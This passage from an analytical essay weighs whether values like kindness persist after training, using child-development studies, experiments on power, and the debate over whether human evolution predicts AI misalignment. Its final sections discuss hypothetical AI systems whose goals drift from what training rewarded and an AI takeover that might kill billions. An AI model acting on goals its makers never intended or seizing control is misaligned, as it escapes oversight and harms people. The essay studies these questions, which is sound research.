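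The same mechanism would make her open to changing her values. An agent that simply wanted to cure cancer would also want to keep wanting it, because losing that desire would make a cure less likely. But if Byrnes is right, people mostly endorse whichever desires would impress their friends and idols, and that doesn't protect the desires they have now. If the woman's friends admire people who reconsider their views, she will be glad to reconsider hers, and if she comes to admire different people, her idea of a good person may change too. This would fit the Bennington students, who took on the politics of their new surroundings. Byrnes's account is less reassuring than shard theory, in which values tend to preserve themselves, because her kindness would be only about as secure as her choice of whom to admire.

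All this is a hypothesis. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) traces both compassion and the drive to feel liked to a single conjectured circuit deep in the brain, and nobody has yet identified the cells involved. Research on pride offers some indirect support. Estrada, writing for the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports on a 2018 study led by Daniel Sznycer, who describes pride as "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts that others value. His team found that in ten small-scale societies, the acts people expected to be proud of were largely the ones that others in their community said they would admire. Approval reward predicts this result, but it would also occur if people learned what is admirable and judged themselves by it, with no imagined audience.

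### Children who respond differently to discipline

*Endogenous alignment* (2026) argues that reward and punishment work on children because instinctive behaviours make them trainable. If so, a child without some of those instincts should react differently to the same upbringing.

Psychologists say children have callous-unemotional traits if they show little guilt, little concern for other people's feelings and little emotion in general. In a 1997 study by Paul Frick and colleagues, children without these traits behaved worse when parenting was poor, while children with the traits behaved badly regardless of parenting.

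In 2005, David Hawes and Mark Dadds reported on 56 boys aged four to eight with behaviour problems, whose parents took a ten-week course. The parents first learned to reward good behaviour, which worked about equally well for all the boys. They then learned to use time-out, in which a child sits alone for a few minutes. Boys with callous-unemotional traits improved less in this part, and time-out upset them less. A father's frown presumably also works by making a child feel bad, so it would teach such a boy less.

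Genes seem to matter a great deal. Essi Viding and colleagues studied seven-year-old twins in 2005 and estimated that the heritability of serious antisocial behaviour was 81% in children with callous-unemotional traits and 30% in those without. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Psychopathy* combined 16 samples of twins and found that genes and individual experience accounted for differences in psychopathic traits, while the shared home did not.

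Upbringing may still help these children. In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 adopted children who had no genetic link to their adoptive mothers. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous, but this inherited risk had much less effect if the adoptive mother often praised the child or responded warmly to good behaviour. So praise may matter most for the children who seem hardest to teach, although the researchers observed how much praise children received and didn't assign it at random.

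Treatment evidently improves callous children's behaviour more easily than it makes them care about others. Samantha Perlstein and colleagues pooled treatment trials in 2023 and found that the behaviour of children with callous-unemotional traits improved about as much as that of other children with behaviour problems. The callous children behaved worse than the others both before and after treatment. Their callous traits hardly changed on average (0.09 standard deviations), though they fell by 0.21 in programmes that trained parents.

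These children are evidence that a father's lessons are not enough to produce kindness. Most of them receive the same kinds of praise and correction as everyone else and grow up roughly as clever, but some never come to care much about other people. That suggests that lessons in kindness depend on emotional reactions that most children are born with. It doesn't show whether people need those reactions only to learn kindness or also to keep it.

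### Power over other people

Most people spend their lives among others who could report them, refuse to work with them or hit them back. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes weighs whether kindness would survive without this rough equality of power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. On a pessimistic reading, he imagines this only because it could happen, and a person powerful enough to rule it out would have nothing to stop them from lying. But Byrnes notices that he dreads getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, while he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in being honest is the main thing that stops him from lying.

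He concludes that such motives can survive extreme inequality of power, but only if they form in the right way. A person who heard people she admired praise honesty may have learned to seem honest rather than to value honesty, and he thinks seeming honest is easier to learn. The father who praised sharing faced the same difficulty.

Introspection can't settle this, and some of the best-known experiments on power have not held up. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues had some people remember a time when they had power over someone, and others a time when someone had power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their own forehead. A third of the first group drew it the right way round for themselves and backwards for anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the second group, which suggested that power makes people forget other points of view. A project called Many Labs 3 repeated the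 experiment at about 20 sites and found practically no difference. Paul Piff and colleagues had a similar fate. They reported in 2012 that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians, but two later replications of their field studies didn't find it. (An expensive car is also a rather poor measure of power.)

Experiments that give people actual control over others' money are more convincing. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues put randomly chosen participants in charge of either one follower or three, and gave them either a few or many ways to divide the money. Leaders with more followers or more options more often enriched themselves in ways that left the group as a whole worse off. Scoring well on an earlier honesty test did not fully prevent this.

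People can treat someone with no power better than someone with a little. Michel Handgraaf and colleagues showed this in 2008 with a version of the ultimatum game in which they varied how much money the player making the offer would lose if the other player refused. Offers shrank as the other player's power fell, but rose again when she had none. The people making the offers felt more responsible for a powerless player. In the simplest game of this kind, where one player decides how much to give, Christoph Engel's 2011 review found that people gave away 28% of the money on average, although 36% gave nothing.

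Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel studied parking in New York as a test outside the laboratory. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore parking fines without being punished, and they ran up about 150,000 unpaid tickets in five years. Diplomats from countries with little corruption mostly paid or parked legally anyway, and those from Norway and Sweden had no unpaid tickets. Diplomats from very corrupt countries had many. When the city gained the power to take away diplomatic number plates, unpaid tickets fell by almost 98%.

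The diplomats kept behaving as they had learned to at home after the penalties had gone, in some cases for years. But among those who did misbehave, a credible penalty stopped almost all of the misbehaviour that their upbringing had not prevented. Parking legally is only loosely related to kindness, though, and the Scandinavians still had colleagues at home whose opinion they presumably cared about.

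None of these people had anything like complete power. Players in a laboratory control a few dollars for an hour, with a researcher looking on. Some rulers have had far more power, but people who fight their way to absolute power were probably not typical to begin with. The way ordinary people treat animals is better evidence of how they treat those who can never retaliate.

### Animals

People kill around 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after a life in cramped conditions. Most of the people who pay for this are kind to their friends, and plenty would be horrified to see anyone kick a dog. We would expect this if kindness depends partly on the other party's ability to retaliate, return a favour or think badly of us, but it would be hard to explain if kindness simply extended to whatever can suffer.

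Another explanation is that people avoid noticing suffering. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that if another creature's suffering is unpleasant to us, we can get relief by helping it or by not thinking about it. We can also come to see the creature as unimportant, or as a sort of machine. Brock Bastian and colleagues found evidence of this in 2012. People who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards attributed less of a mind to the animal it came from than people who expected to eat fruit did. So meat eaters may have ordinary sympathy for animals and a strong motive to suppress it.

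Children seem to prioritize humans over animals less than adults do. In two studies published in 2021, Matti Wilks and colleagues asked 622 people, a mix of adults and children aged five to nine, whom they would save in imaginary emergencies. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. They cared less about pigs, but most would still save ten pigs rather than one human. Wilks and colleagues think people probably learn from their society that humans matter far more than animals.

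If these studies are right, they are evidence against the idea that kindness widens as people grow more capable. Between six and thirty, people learn a lot about what pigs can feel and become much better able to help them, yet they seem to give pigs less moral weight. Their training would still have lasted, but it would have taught them whom to leave out. A milder explanation could be that six-year-olds don't grasp how much a person's death hurts those left behind, or that they just like dogs. The studies also compared today's children with today's adults, so they can't show that any child's views changed with age.

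Shard theorists point to exceptions. Most parents use their power over their babies to look after them, some owners spend a lot of money on elderly cats, and some people give up meat for the sake of animals they will never meet. So human brains can learn to care about beings that have no power over them. But babies and pets have features that bring out care, such as big eyes and expressive faces, and owners get affection in return. The people who give up meat are a better example because they get no affection from the animals they spare, but they are a small minority.

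### Stored kindness and renewed kindness

The woman may have kept her kindness from childhood as a value that needs no further support. Or approval, real or imagined, and the reactions of people whose goodwill she needs might continually renew it. *Social drives 1* firmly supports the second explanation. Byrnes argues there that a desire persists only if it keeps predicting reward, and that the brain otherwise soon unlearns it.

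Cases of brain damage suggest that kindness depends partly on the front of the brain. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had injured this region before they were 16 months old. They lied, stole and showed no remorse despite stable homes, and they reasoned about moral dilemmas like small children. People who suffer similar injuries as adults often behave badly too, but they can still say what would be right. Frontotemporal dementia, which damages the same region late in life, can make a considerate person callous within a few years. Mario Mendez and colleagues reported in 2005 that 16 of 28 patients with it had committed acts such as theft, assault or unwanted sexual approaches, compared with 2 of 28 patients with Alzheimer's disease. Even someone who has been kind for sixty years can therefore stop being kind. But the disease might destroy either a stored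 value or the source of a continuing reward, and we can't tell from these cases which the patients had lost.

A longer follow-up of the mentored children would help a little. Their advantage fell from 0.27 to 0.22 standard deviations in two years. If that drop was real and continued at the same proportional rate, the advantage would be about 0.10 ten years after the mentoring ended. If the drop was noise, or a partial loss that then stopped, the advantage should still be around 0.2. But even a steady 0.2 wouldn't prove that the kindness would last without outside support, because the children have been living among people who approve of it.

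To tell whether kindness is stored or still depends on rewards such as approval, researchers would need to study people who no longer get anything out of approval, even imagined approval, but whose memory, reasoning and other feelings are intact. A very selective injury or drug might produce such people. Researchers would give them repeated chances to give something up to help someone in secret. If their kindness had depended on approval, it should fade with use more than with time, because the brain unlearns a desire when the expected reward fails to come. At a learning rate of 0.01, each unrewarded act would remove 1% of the remaining expectation, leaving about 37% after 100 secret kindnesses. The people who had helped most often would then be the first to stop. If they kept helping at the same rate, approval could not have been sustaining their kindness, but pleasure at other people's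 relief still might be, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with that pleasure dulled too. They could call the kindness stored only if it stayed level in both tests.

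## Whether humans abandoned what evolution selected for

The evidence so far comes from individual lifetimes, while the evolution comparison draws on the history of the whole species. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky spreads the argument over several points, which fit together roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness, and nothing else, throughout human prehistory. The criterion was exact and very simple.
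2. It nevertheless produced people who don't have fitness as a goal. They want things like food, sex, friends and children.
3. In the ancestral environment, those wants led people to do much the same as someone who was seeking fitness, so the difference hardly showed.
4. Technology and self-examination then gave people new options, and what they wanted came apart from what selection favoured.
5. We should expect the same of an AI that becomes highly capable after training on some criterion of ours.

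By Yudkowsky's dates, humans departed from what evolution selected for near the end of a 50,000-year rise in their knowledge and skill, so someone who had watched for almost all of that time would have seen little wrong.

He also explains why skill should hold up better than goals. A hunter who is wrong about where the deer are goes hungry, so the world corrects false beliefs, but it doesn't correct a goal that happens to give the right results. Someone who wants fruit because it is sweet does as well as someone who wants it because it will help her raise children, as long as the only sweet things around are fruit and honey.

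Yudkowsky and Soares retell the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and say more about why selection produces such stand-ins for fitness. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online companion, uses squirrels as an example. To bury nuts as part of a plan to have offspring, a squirrel would need to understand winter, food and mating, and squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had the brain for that. Selection could much more easily produce an urge to bury nuts. The urge is also crude, since the few studies on the subject suggest that squirrels fail to recover 70% or more of their nuts.

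The taste for sugar is a similar stand-in, in this case for energy. It led people to make Oreos, but also sucralose, which provides no energy, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

The book also claims that such outcomes are very hard to foresee. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson takes as central to the book's argument the claim that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances. A character in Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* disagrees. She thinks aliens who studied prehistoric people could have predicted that their civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun, not gene frequencies. She is probably right, since prehistoric people already had those tastes. But the dialogue's pessimist replies that aliens that good at prediction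 would also foresee strange goals in AI systems that the systems' human makers can't see.

### Births and sperm banks

The argument requires that people neglect fitness, and birth rates are the obvious test. *A lot of people want kids*, also from the book's companion, notes that births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023. In the most industrialised regions, they fell from three or four to two or fewer. The United Nations' 2024 estimates put the world average at about 2.25.

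Suppose that women in some country have 1.4 children each, which is close to the recent average in the European Union, and that 2.1 would keep the population steady. (The extra 0.1 makes up for girls who die young and for the slight excess of boys at birth.) If nobody moves in or out, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before. After $n$ generations, a population that started at $N_0$ has shrunk to

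$$N_n = N_0\left(\frac{1.4}{2.1}\right)^n.$$

After ten generations, or about 300 years, only 1.7% of the original population is left, so a country of 100 million people would shrink to 1.7 million.

That is not a forecast, because groups with more children make up more of each new generation. Suppose 5% of the population have three children per woman and all their descendants do the same. The population falls to about 40% of its starting size after four generations, but after ten it is nearly 80% above its starting size, and 99% of people belong to the group that began as 5%.

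In practice, some children leave such groups. If 30% left in each generation, the group would stop growing, since $(3/2.1) \times 0.7 = 1$. Among Americans from the most religious homes, about 18% have left their childhood religion. If 18% left in each generation, the group would still grow about fivefold in ten generations, compared with 35-fold if nobody left.

So we don't know whether low birth rates will last. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* presents the real disagreement as whether evolved drives serve fitness only in conditions like those in which they evolved, or more widely. A few generations of falling birth rates can't settle that question.

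Having few children could also increase fitness in the long run, if those children do so well that they produce more grandchildren. Anna Goodman and colleagues tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 Swedes born in the early twentieth century, and of their descendants. Children from smaller families got better marks at school and earned more as adults, but people who had small families still had fewer descendants.

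Sperm donation is better evidence than birth rates because it removes most of the usual burdens of having children. A few men have fathered hundreds of children this way. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered one of them, Jonathan Meijer, to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550. A man with 200 donor children passes on 100 times as many copies of his genes as a man with two children. By comparison, the gene variant that lets adults digest milk spread unusually fast among humans, and a common estimate of its reproductive advantage is about 5% per generation.

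If men cared mainly about fitness, they would compete for the chance to have 200 children through a sperm bank. Births are limited, so not every man could do this, and banks could charge for the chance. Instead, sperm and egg banks pay their donors. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares remarks that people who really cared about reproduction would compete to get into these banks as hard as they compete over higher education. Most men presumably feel little desire for children they will never meet, because their ancestors could not have hundreds of them through a clinic.

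### Whether eight billion people count as a success

The boldest reply is that evolution got what it selected for. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that we should judge the species and not the individual. In many species most individuals never reproduce, so a childless person proves nothing. Humans as a whole are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical species of great ape. Cannell adds that if intelligence tended to make a species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out, and we don't. (This last point is weak, because intelligence like ours may simply be rare.)

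Critics answered that he was using the wrong measure. Selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. Suppose a share $p$ of a population carries some gene. Individuals without it leave $1 - 0.3p$ offspring each, where 1 is enough to replace them, and carriers leave 10% more. The gene therefore spreads until everyone has it. By then, each individual leaves $1.1 \times 0.7 = 0.77$ offspring, and the population shrinks by nearly a quarter each generation.

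An essay on Read the Sequences describes a real gene of this kind in some mice. Males with the gene father only sons, all of whom carry it and father only sons themselves. If nothing stopped the gene, the mice would eventually run out of females.

Cannell replied that species have evolved defences against such genes, and that humans score well on any reasonable measure. He continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* with a critic who writes as TekhneMakre. TekhneMakre argued that nearly all of human design came from competition within the species, not between species. If so, the relevant measure is how many more copies of their genes people could leave if they tried, and most people in rich countries could leave a lot more.

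The growth of the human population is also weak evidence about what people want. Soares compares the theory that prehistoric people cared about reproducing with the theory that they cared about things that merely went along with it. Both theories predict that cleverer people would leave more descendants, so early success doesn't favour either. Their predictions differ only once people can have sex without having children. TekhneMakre argues similarly about later growth that people develop technology for their own reasons, and that for a while the power it gives them also multiplies their genes.

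Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection* makes a broader claim than Cannell's, calling humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection" in an expansive sense. One reader replied that this supports the claim that AI will eventually be very good at surviving, but not that it will do what its makers trained it to do. That objection seems right, and it also applies to much of Cannell's case.

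Still, Cannell's reply shows that minds can serve a target for a very long time without caring about it, even as they become far more capable, if what they care about is close enough to that target. He accepts that it helps to have many different people whose quirks average out. He estimates a 50% to 90% chance that, if a single medieval person had suddenly gained the power to take over the world, the result would still have been fairly good for human fitness.

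### Wanting children and avoiding them

A more modest reply is that most people still want children. In 2022 Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal reported that about 22% of adults in Michigan neither had children nor wanted any. Most of the others had children or hoped to.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that wanting children is not the same as wanting to pass on one's genes. Suppose doctors could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules that would protect her from every illness and leave her personality unchanged. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that many parents would be thrilled once the treatment had proved safe, even though it would remove every gene they had passed on to her. This is plausible, and adoptive parents already love children who don't share their genes.

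But people aren't indifferent to genetic connection either. Many couples go through several rounds of IVF before they consider adoption. They may want to experience pregnancy or have a child who takes after them, but before anyone knew about genes, wanting these things was about as close as a person could come to caring about genes.

Contraception is also older than the argument suggests. Cannell notes that forms of condom go back at least 5,000 years and that many tribal peoples knew of herbal methods. Parents could also kill or neglect a baby they didn't want. Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy reported in 1984 that 54 of 141 births they recorded among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, ended in infanticide. So desire for sex was never enough to keep the species going. People also had to want children, or at least be willing to raise them, and they have always weighed that against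 other things. On this view, circumstances have changed more than people have. A farmer's children can soon help with the work, while a forager's, like an accountant's, need support for many years.

This is a fair correction to the idea that contraception suddenly broke a link between sex and children. However, limiting births doesn't always reduce fitness. A mother who has to carry her baby for miles while she looks for food may raise more children if she has them further apart. That reason doesn't apply to a couple who stop at one child despite having a spare bedroom and plenty of food. Pessimists need only claim that the same drives now lead to much lower fitness than people could achieve, not that the drives themselves have changed.

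### A process with no intentions

Accusing humans of failing evolution may make no sense. Macmillan's *Evolution*, a textbook chapter, explains that natural selection "has no intention and strives toward no goal". TekhneMakre moved towards this view during the dialogue with Cannell, deciding that evolution doesn't plan ahead and has no goal for humans to be misaligned with.

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* goes further, suggesting that we describe natural selection as we describe a farmer's breeding. We say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, though we could define fitness as whatever selection favours and say he breeds them for fitness. In the same way, we can say that evolution selected people for mating, hunting, finding allies and avoiding disease. People still want to do most of those things, so the outcome looks much more like successful training.

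This description leaves out what the items on the list have in common, which is that they were all selected because they helped our ancestors reproduce. For comparison, when soot darkened the trees around English cities, dark peppered moths became more common, and when the air cleared, pale ones did. Saying that birds ate the moths they could see, so the better-hidden ones left more offspring, explains more than saying that the moths were selected for darkness and then for paleness.

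The pessimists' argument also works if evolution intended nothing. It requires only a process that selected very strongly for one thing and a mind that ended up pursuing another, and TekhneMakre still thinks humans are an example. Unlike natural selection, AI developers have intentions and can act on them during training, which is one reason Pope thinks evolution is the wrong comparison. But those intentions help only if they affect what the AI comes to want. People who know exactly what selection favoured don't feel obliged to pursue it, and an AI could be just as indifferent to its makers' hopes.

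### A criterion that nobody held as a value

Humans neglect fitness, as the pessimists say, but they didn't abandon it, because they had never held it as a value. Biologists have had the concept of inclusive fitness only since 1964, so for nearly all of human history nobody could have wanted it under that description, and very few people have wanted it since. Fitness was a selection criterion. It determined which genes became more common, and a criterion like that can shape what people want without being something they want.

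To find out whether values last, we have to start with values that people actually held. Evolution produced several, and they have lasted fairly well:

| What selection favoured | What people came to want | What happened as technology advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Getting enough energy | Sweet food | They still want it, and some of it now has no energy |
| Leaving surviving offspring | Their children's happiness | They still want it, and have fewer children |
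| Having useful allies | Friendship | They still want it, including with people who are no use to them |

Cannell objects that many people did value something very close to fitness, citing the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply and the old nobility's concern for their bloodlines. If he is right, the wish for large families is the closest example of a value that humanity has dropped. This should worry anyone who hopes that kindness will last, because parents and priests taught people to want large families much as they taught them to be kind. But the change happened largely between generations, as children became more expensive and large families less admired, so it doesn't show that people who firmly held the value lost it as they grew more intelligent.

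For the woman who still shares at thirty-four, the criterion was whatever earned her father's praise, and the value is whatever she came to care about as a result. Human evolution is a good reason for her father to doubt that the two were the same, but a much weaker reason to fear that she would lose a value she had acquired.

Pessimists can accept this distinction and still worry that an AI might perfectly keep values that are wrong. A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that both sides agree a trained mind could want what its training rewarded but won't necessarily do so. They disagree about how likely training is to fail completely, and about whether wanting something closely related is good enough. The commenter thinks the human case offers little help with either disagreement, because the answers depend on the training method and on how much power the mind gains. A more powerful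 mind has more ways to get what it wants without producing what its trainers wanted.

### Why both sides claim kindness to strangers

Kindness to strangers is a departure from fitness that most people are glad of. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others tends to spread if

$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the person helped (both in numbers of offspring), and $r$ is how closely they are related. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and about zero for strangers.

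Suppose the other heirs to the aunt's estate are the woman's cousins, and let money stand in for offspring. By valuing the furniture honestly, she gives up $100 she could have taken from them unnoticed. Their gain counts only an eighth as much towards her fitness, or $12.50, so selection favours cheating. If the other heirs were strangers, their gain would count for almost nothing. Helping strangers can still increase the helper's fitness if they return the favour or if it improves the helper's reputation, but neither is likely when someone gives anonymously to a child abroad.

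In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of their book's companion, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that kindness to everyone goes at least slightly against the direction of natural selection. They suggest that human ancestors learned to predict other people by using their own brains as a model, and that this is why we wince when someone drops a rock on his toe. They are delighted by this outcome but regard it as an accident. To them, it shows that a mind can come to treasure something its training never aimed at. An AI could be just as attached to something its makers never aimed at, and there is no guarantee that it would be as good as kindness.

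Optimists can cite the same fact as evidence that values last. Biologists have known for decades why selection gives so little direct support to helping strangers, and hardly anyone has taken this as a reason to stop helping them. People have also gained far more power over the world, and they haven't used it to make themselves care only about spreading their genes.

These interpretations are compatible. If minds tend to keep their values, whatever process produced them, that is reassuring about a kind mind and worrying about an unkind one. The optimists' evidence would be stronger, though, if kindness to strangers usually required more sacrifice. Few people give away so much that they have fewer children as a result, so most have never had to choose between kindness and even the family they want.

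## Which comparison fits the training of an AI

A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT starts as billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. In the first phase of training, pretraining, it predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Developers then use reinforcement, in which the model answers questions or attempts tasks, people or other AI systems score the results, and gradient descent makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

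This isn't much like either natural selection or a childhood, but it has more in common with a childhood.

| | Natural selection | One person's lifetime | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process adjusts | Genes, which build brains that then learn | Connections in the brain | Parameters |
| How often | Once a generation | Many times a second | After every batch of examples |
| Who watches and corrects | Nobody | Parents, who see some of the behaviour and none of the thoughts | Developers, who can test behaviour at will and partly inspect the model's internals |
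| What becomes of the learning | Only genes carry over | It dies with the person, except for what she taught or wrote down | Developers can copy it exactly |

### Pope's case for lifetime learning

Pope's main argument, from 2022, is that natural selection shaped human values only indirectly, while gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour, much as experience changes a person's brain. Natural selection changed genes, which set up the brain's learning and rewards, and each person's values grew out of those and her experience. If we already knew everything about a girl's reward circuitry and upbringing, knowing how her ancestors evolved would not help us predict her values any better.

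The human genome is also much smaller than a large language model or a brain. It has about three billion letters, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters and a brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections. The number of parameters strongly affects how AI systems learn, so Pope prefers to compare large systems with other large systems.

He also argues that selection had almost no chance of making people value inclusive fitness. Selection can only favour a tendency that some individuals have more of than others, and none of our distant ancestors had the concept of inclusive fitness, so none was more inclined than the rest to value it. The girl with the grapes, by contrast, can think about her playmates from a very early age, so her father's praise can reinforce her concern for them.

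Lifetimes also provide more evidence, because humans evolved once but billions of people have grown up, and researchers can still run experiments on children. "Billions" overstates the advantage, though, because people have so much in common. Let $\rho$ be how closely two people resemble each other in the respect that matters, compared with two minds picked from all those that some kind of training could produce. Then $n$ people tell us about as much as

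$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

unrelated minds. If $\rho$ is only 0.1, eight billion people are worth about ten. Pope accepts that humans are a tiny sample of possible minds, but replies that human evolution is an even smaller one.

In 2022 he put rough weights on the evidence about how training shapes values. He gave about 60% to lifetime learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, such as economics and existing AI systems. He later added that he had come to put much more weight on results from AI itself.

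Pope considers most people misaligned with their own reward circuitry, because they wouldn't press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a member of their family. But their values still have a lot in common with what they found rewarding while growing up. He thinks that someone who grew up loving dogs would be very unlikely to wipe them out if she gained enormous power, although he admits that many people would ruin themselves by recklessly altering their own minds.

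### Why human abilities took off

In 2023 Pope addressed the most alarming part of the evolution comparison, the sudden growth in human ability that led people away from what natural selection had favored. He thinks that culture caused this growth and that nothing similar will happen in AI training.

In most animals, nearly everything that one generation learns dies with it, and only genes carry information forward. Suppose a brain updates itself just twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. Then each person's brain makes about

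$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.3 \text{ billion}$$

updates for every one that selection makes to the genes. If culture passes on only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. So once people could teach their children enough, progress was bound to speed up enormously, even if brains had hardly changed.

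AI developers put most of their computing into training a few big models. They don't train each model for a billion steps, delete it and then slightly adjust the design of the next one. Pope compares drawing lessons about AI from evolution to drawing lessons about car safety from a manufacturer that fitted landmines as hubcaps. That manufacturer's cars exploded, but this gives other manufacturers no reason to expect the same.

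He also disputes that modern people are an example of a trained system behaving differently in new surroundings. A woman who loves Oreos learned to love them by eating them, not through her ancestors' life on the savannah. She and a distant ancestor are the products of separate training runs, with similar genes but different experiences. This seems right, and it means that contraception and junk food are poor evidence that values drift after they have formed. It is less reassuring about AI systems that keep learning while in use, since that learning would be a new training run.

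Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast, because AI systems can help with AI research and gather their own training data. He expects alignment methods to survive such jumps mostly intact, as they have survived past changes in how developers build models. His forecast is based on experience with models much weaker than the ones that worry Soares.

### What a parent doesn't have to supply

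The lifetime-learning comparison also makes AI developers' job look easier than it is. A daughter is born with reward circuitry shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection, and her father's praise works because she already likes to please him. AI developers have to choose what to reward and write the scoring themselves, so they have to do part of what evolution did as well as what the father does.

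Byrnes made a similar point in 2021, when he argued against using evolution as a model of how people will build AI. He compared the genome to code that a programmer writes, and a lifetime to running that code. Like Pope, he prefers the comparison to lifetime learning, but it worries him more than it worries Pope, because nobody knows how to write the part of the code that makes people kind.

In a 2025 review of the dispute, Byrnes partly agreed with both camps. He agreed that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thought that the pessimists' worry doesn't depend on that comparison. People can learn without a teacher by coming up with ideas, noticing which ones hold together and building on those. A future AI that did this for long enough would gain abilities its developers had never trained, and reality would correct its mistakes about physics but not its aims. He also thought the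 optimists were partly right, because good motives can extend further than skill. Someone who truly wants to help will still want to in situations where she has no idea how.

Evolution is therefore useful mainly as an example of selection for one thing producing minds that want another. It is little help in estimating how often AI training will do the same.

### Parts of human kindness that an AI may lack

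Soares objects to both comparisons because the trained system in each is human. He thinks human kindness depends on many details of human brains and their history, and that a different kind of mind could respond very differently to the same training.

Suppose a mind does adopt some of other people's aims as its own. Soares asks how many it adopts, how long its patience lasts, which kinds of cheating it notices, and where it draws the line between tolerating someone and befriending them. Humans answer these questions in particular ways, and a mind that answered them differently might not seem kind to us at all. People also tend to become corrupt in familiar ways when they gain power, but an AI might be corrupted by something nobody thought to guard against.

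Soares's main example is empathy, which he thinks may come from people using their own minds as a model of other people's. An AI might have nothing like pain, or might model people separately from itself, and then the same lessons would lack the mechanism they depend on. He compares people who expect all minds to resemble ours to someone who knows only biology and expects every powerful vehicle to be tasty when cooked, because horses are.

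Shard theorists reply that human kindness survives some large changes to the processes that produce it. People born blind never receive the rewards that depend on seeing a smile, yet they don't seem to care less about others. This is good evidence against the idea that every detail of those processes matters. But blind children still hear laughter and feel hugs, and the children with callous-unemotional traits suggest that lacking some reactions matters a great deal.

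Byrnes's approval reward may be another part that AI systems lack. Language models might acquire some of its effects indirectly, because they learn to predict text by people who feel pride, shame and a desire for admiration. But a model that imitates such people doesn't necessarily have the reward that keeps them kind. If later training rewards only finished tasks, nothing would reinforce the imitated kindness, and the training could gradually weaken it.

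### How much selection kindness takes

Pope uses bits of selection to estimate how far ordinary human development is from producing someone reliably kind. Choosing the kindest of $n$ people takes $\log_2 n$ bits, because each bit halves the group.

| Choosing the kindest of | Bits of selection |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 10.0 |
| 1 million | 19.9 |
| 100 million | 26.6 |
| 8 billion | 32.9 |

One pessimistic reader guessed that perhaps one person in 100 million could be trusted to be reliably kind to beings with less power. Even then, human development would be only about 27 bits of selection short of reliably producing such people. Pope adds that picking the best of a random group is a terrible way to search, and finds it telling that so little selection makes so much difference.

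The estimate leaves out the difficulty of recognising kindness. The kindest of 1,000 people is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. But suppose we choose by a test that correlates at 0.5 with real kindness, which would be a good test by the standards of the studies of children. The top scorer would be only about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in real kindness, a level that about one person in 19 reaches. Ten bits of selection on the test would produce only about four bits' worth of kindness. Stronger selection might favour whoever is best at impressing the examiners.

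It also takes an ordinary human being as its starting point and leaves out what was needed to produce one. Choosing the best of 1,000 cakes takes ten bits, but that figure doesn't include the work of inventing cake. If AI training produces minds with no kindness at all, choosing among them won't help. And nobody has seen how the kindest person in 100 million would behave with power over everyone else, so we can't be sure that the group includes anyone who would stay kind.

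### Whether a little kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI, asks for much less. He wants to know whether an AI that had taken over would care even slightly about what weaker beings want, enough to leave people alive if doing so required almost no sacrifice.

He points out that humans, the one kind of highly intelligent mind we know of, do care a little about weaker creatures. He is confident that people would collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to what those creatures want. A millionth of the world's annual output is roughly $110 million, and American donors alone give far more than that to causes that help animals and the environment. So he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources.

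Christiano argues that any species about to build a powerful AI, whatever that species was like, would want to know whether the AI would spare it. He is replying to the objection that a single example is weak evidence if we chose to ask about kindness because humans happen to have it. He also thinks that Yudkowsky's list of many separate causes of human kindness weakens the claim that kindness is a fluke. If ten unrelated causes each add a little, minds with ten different causes will probably end up with some kindness too. AI systems have some causes of their own, since they learn from human text and developers reward them for treating people well.

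Christiano nevertheless thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, and he agrees that long training in situations where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove that kindness.

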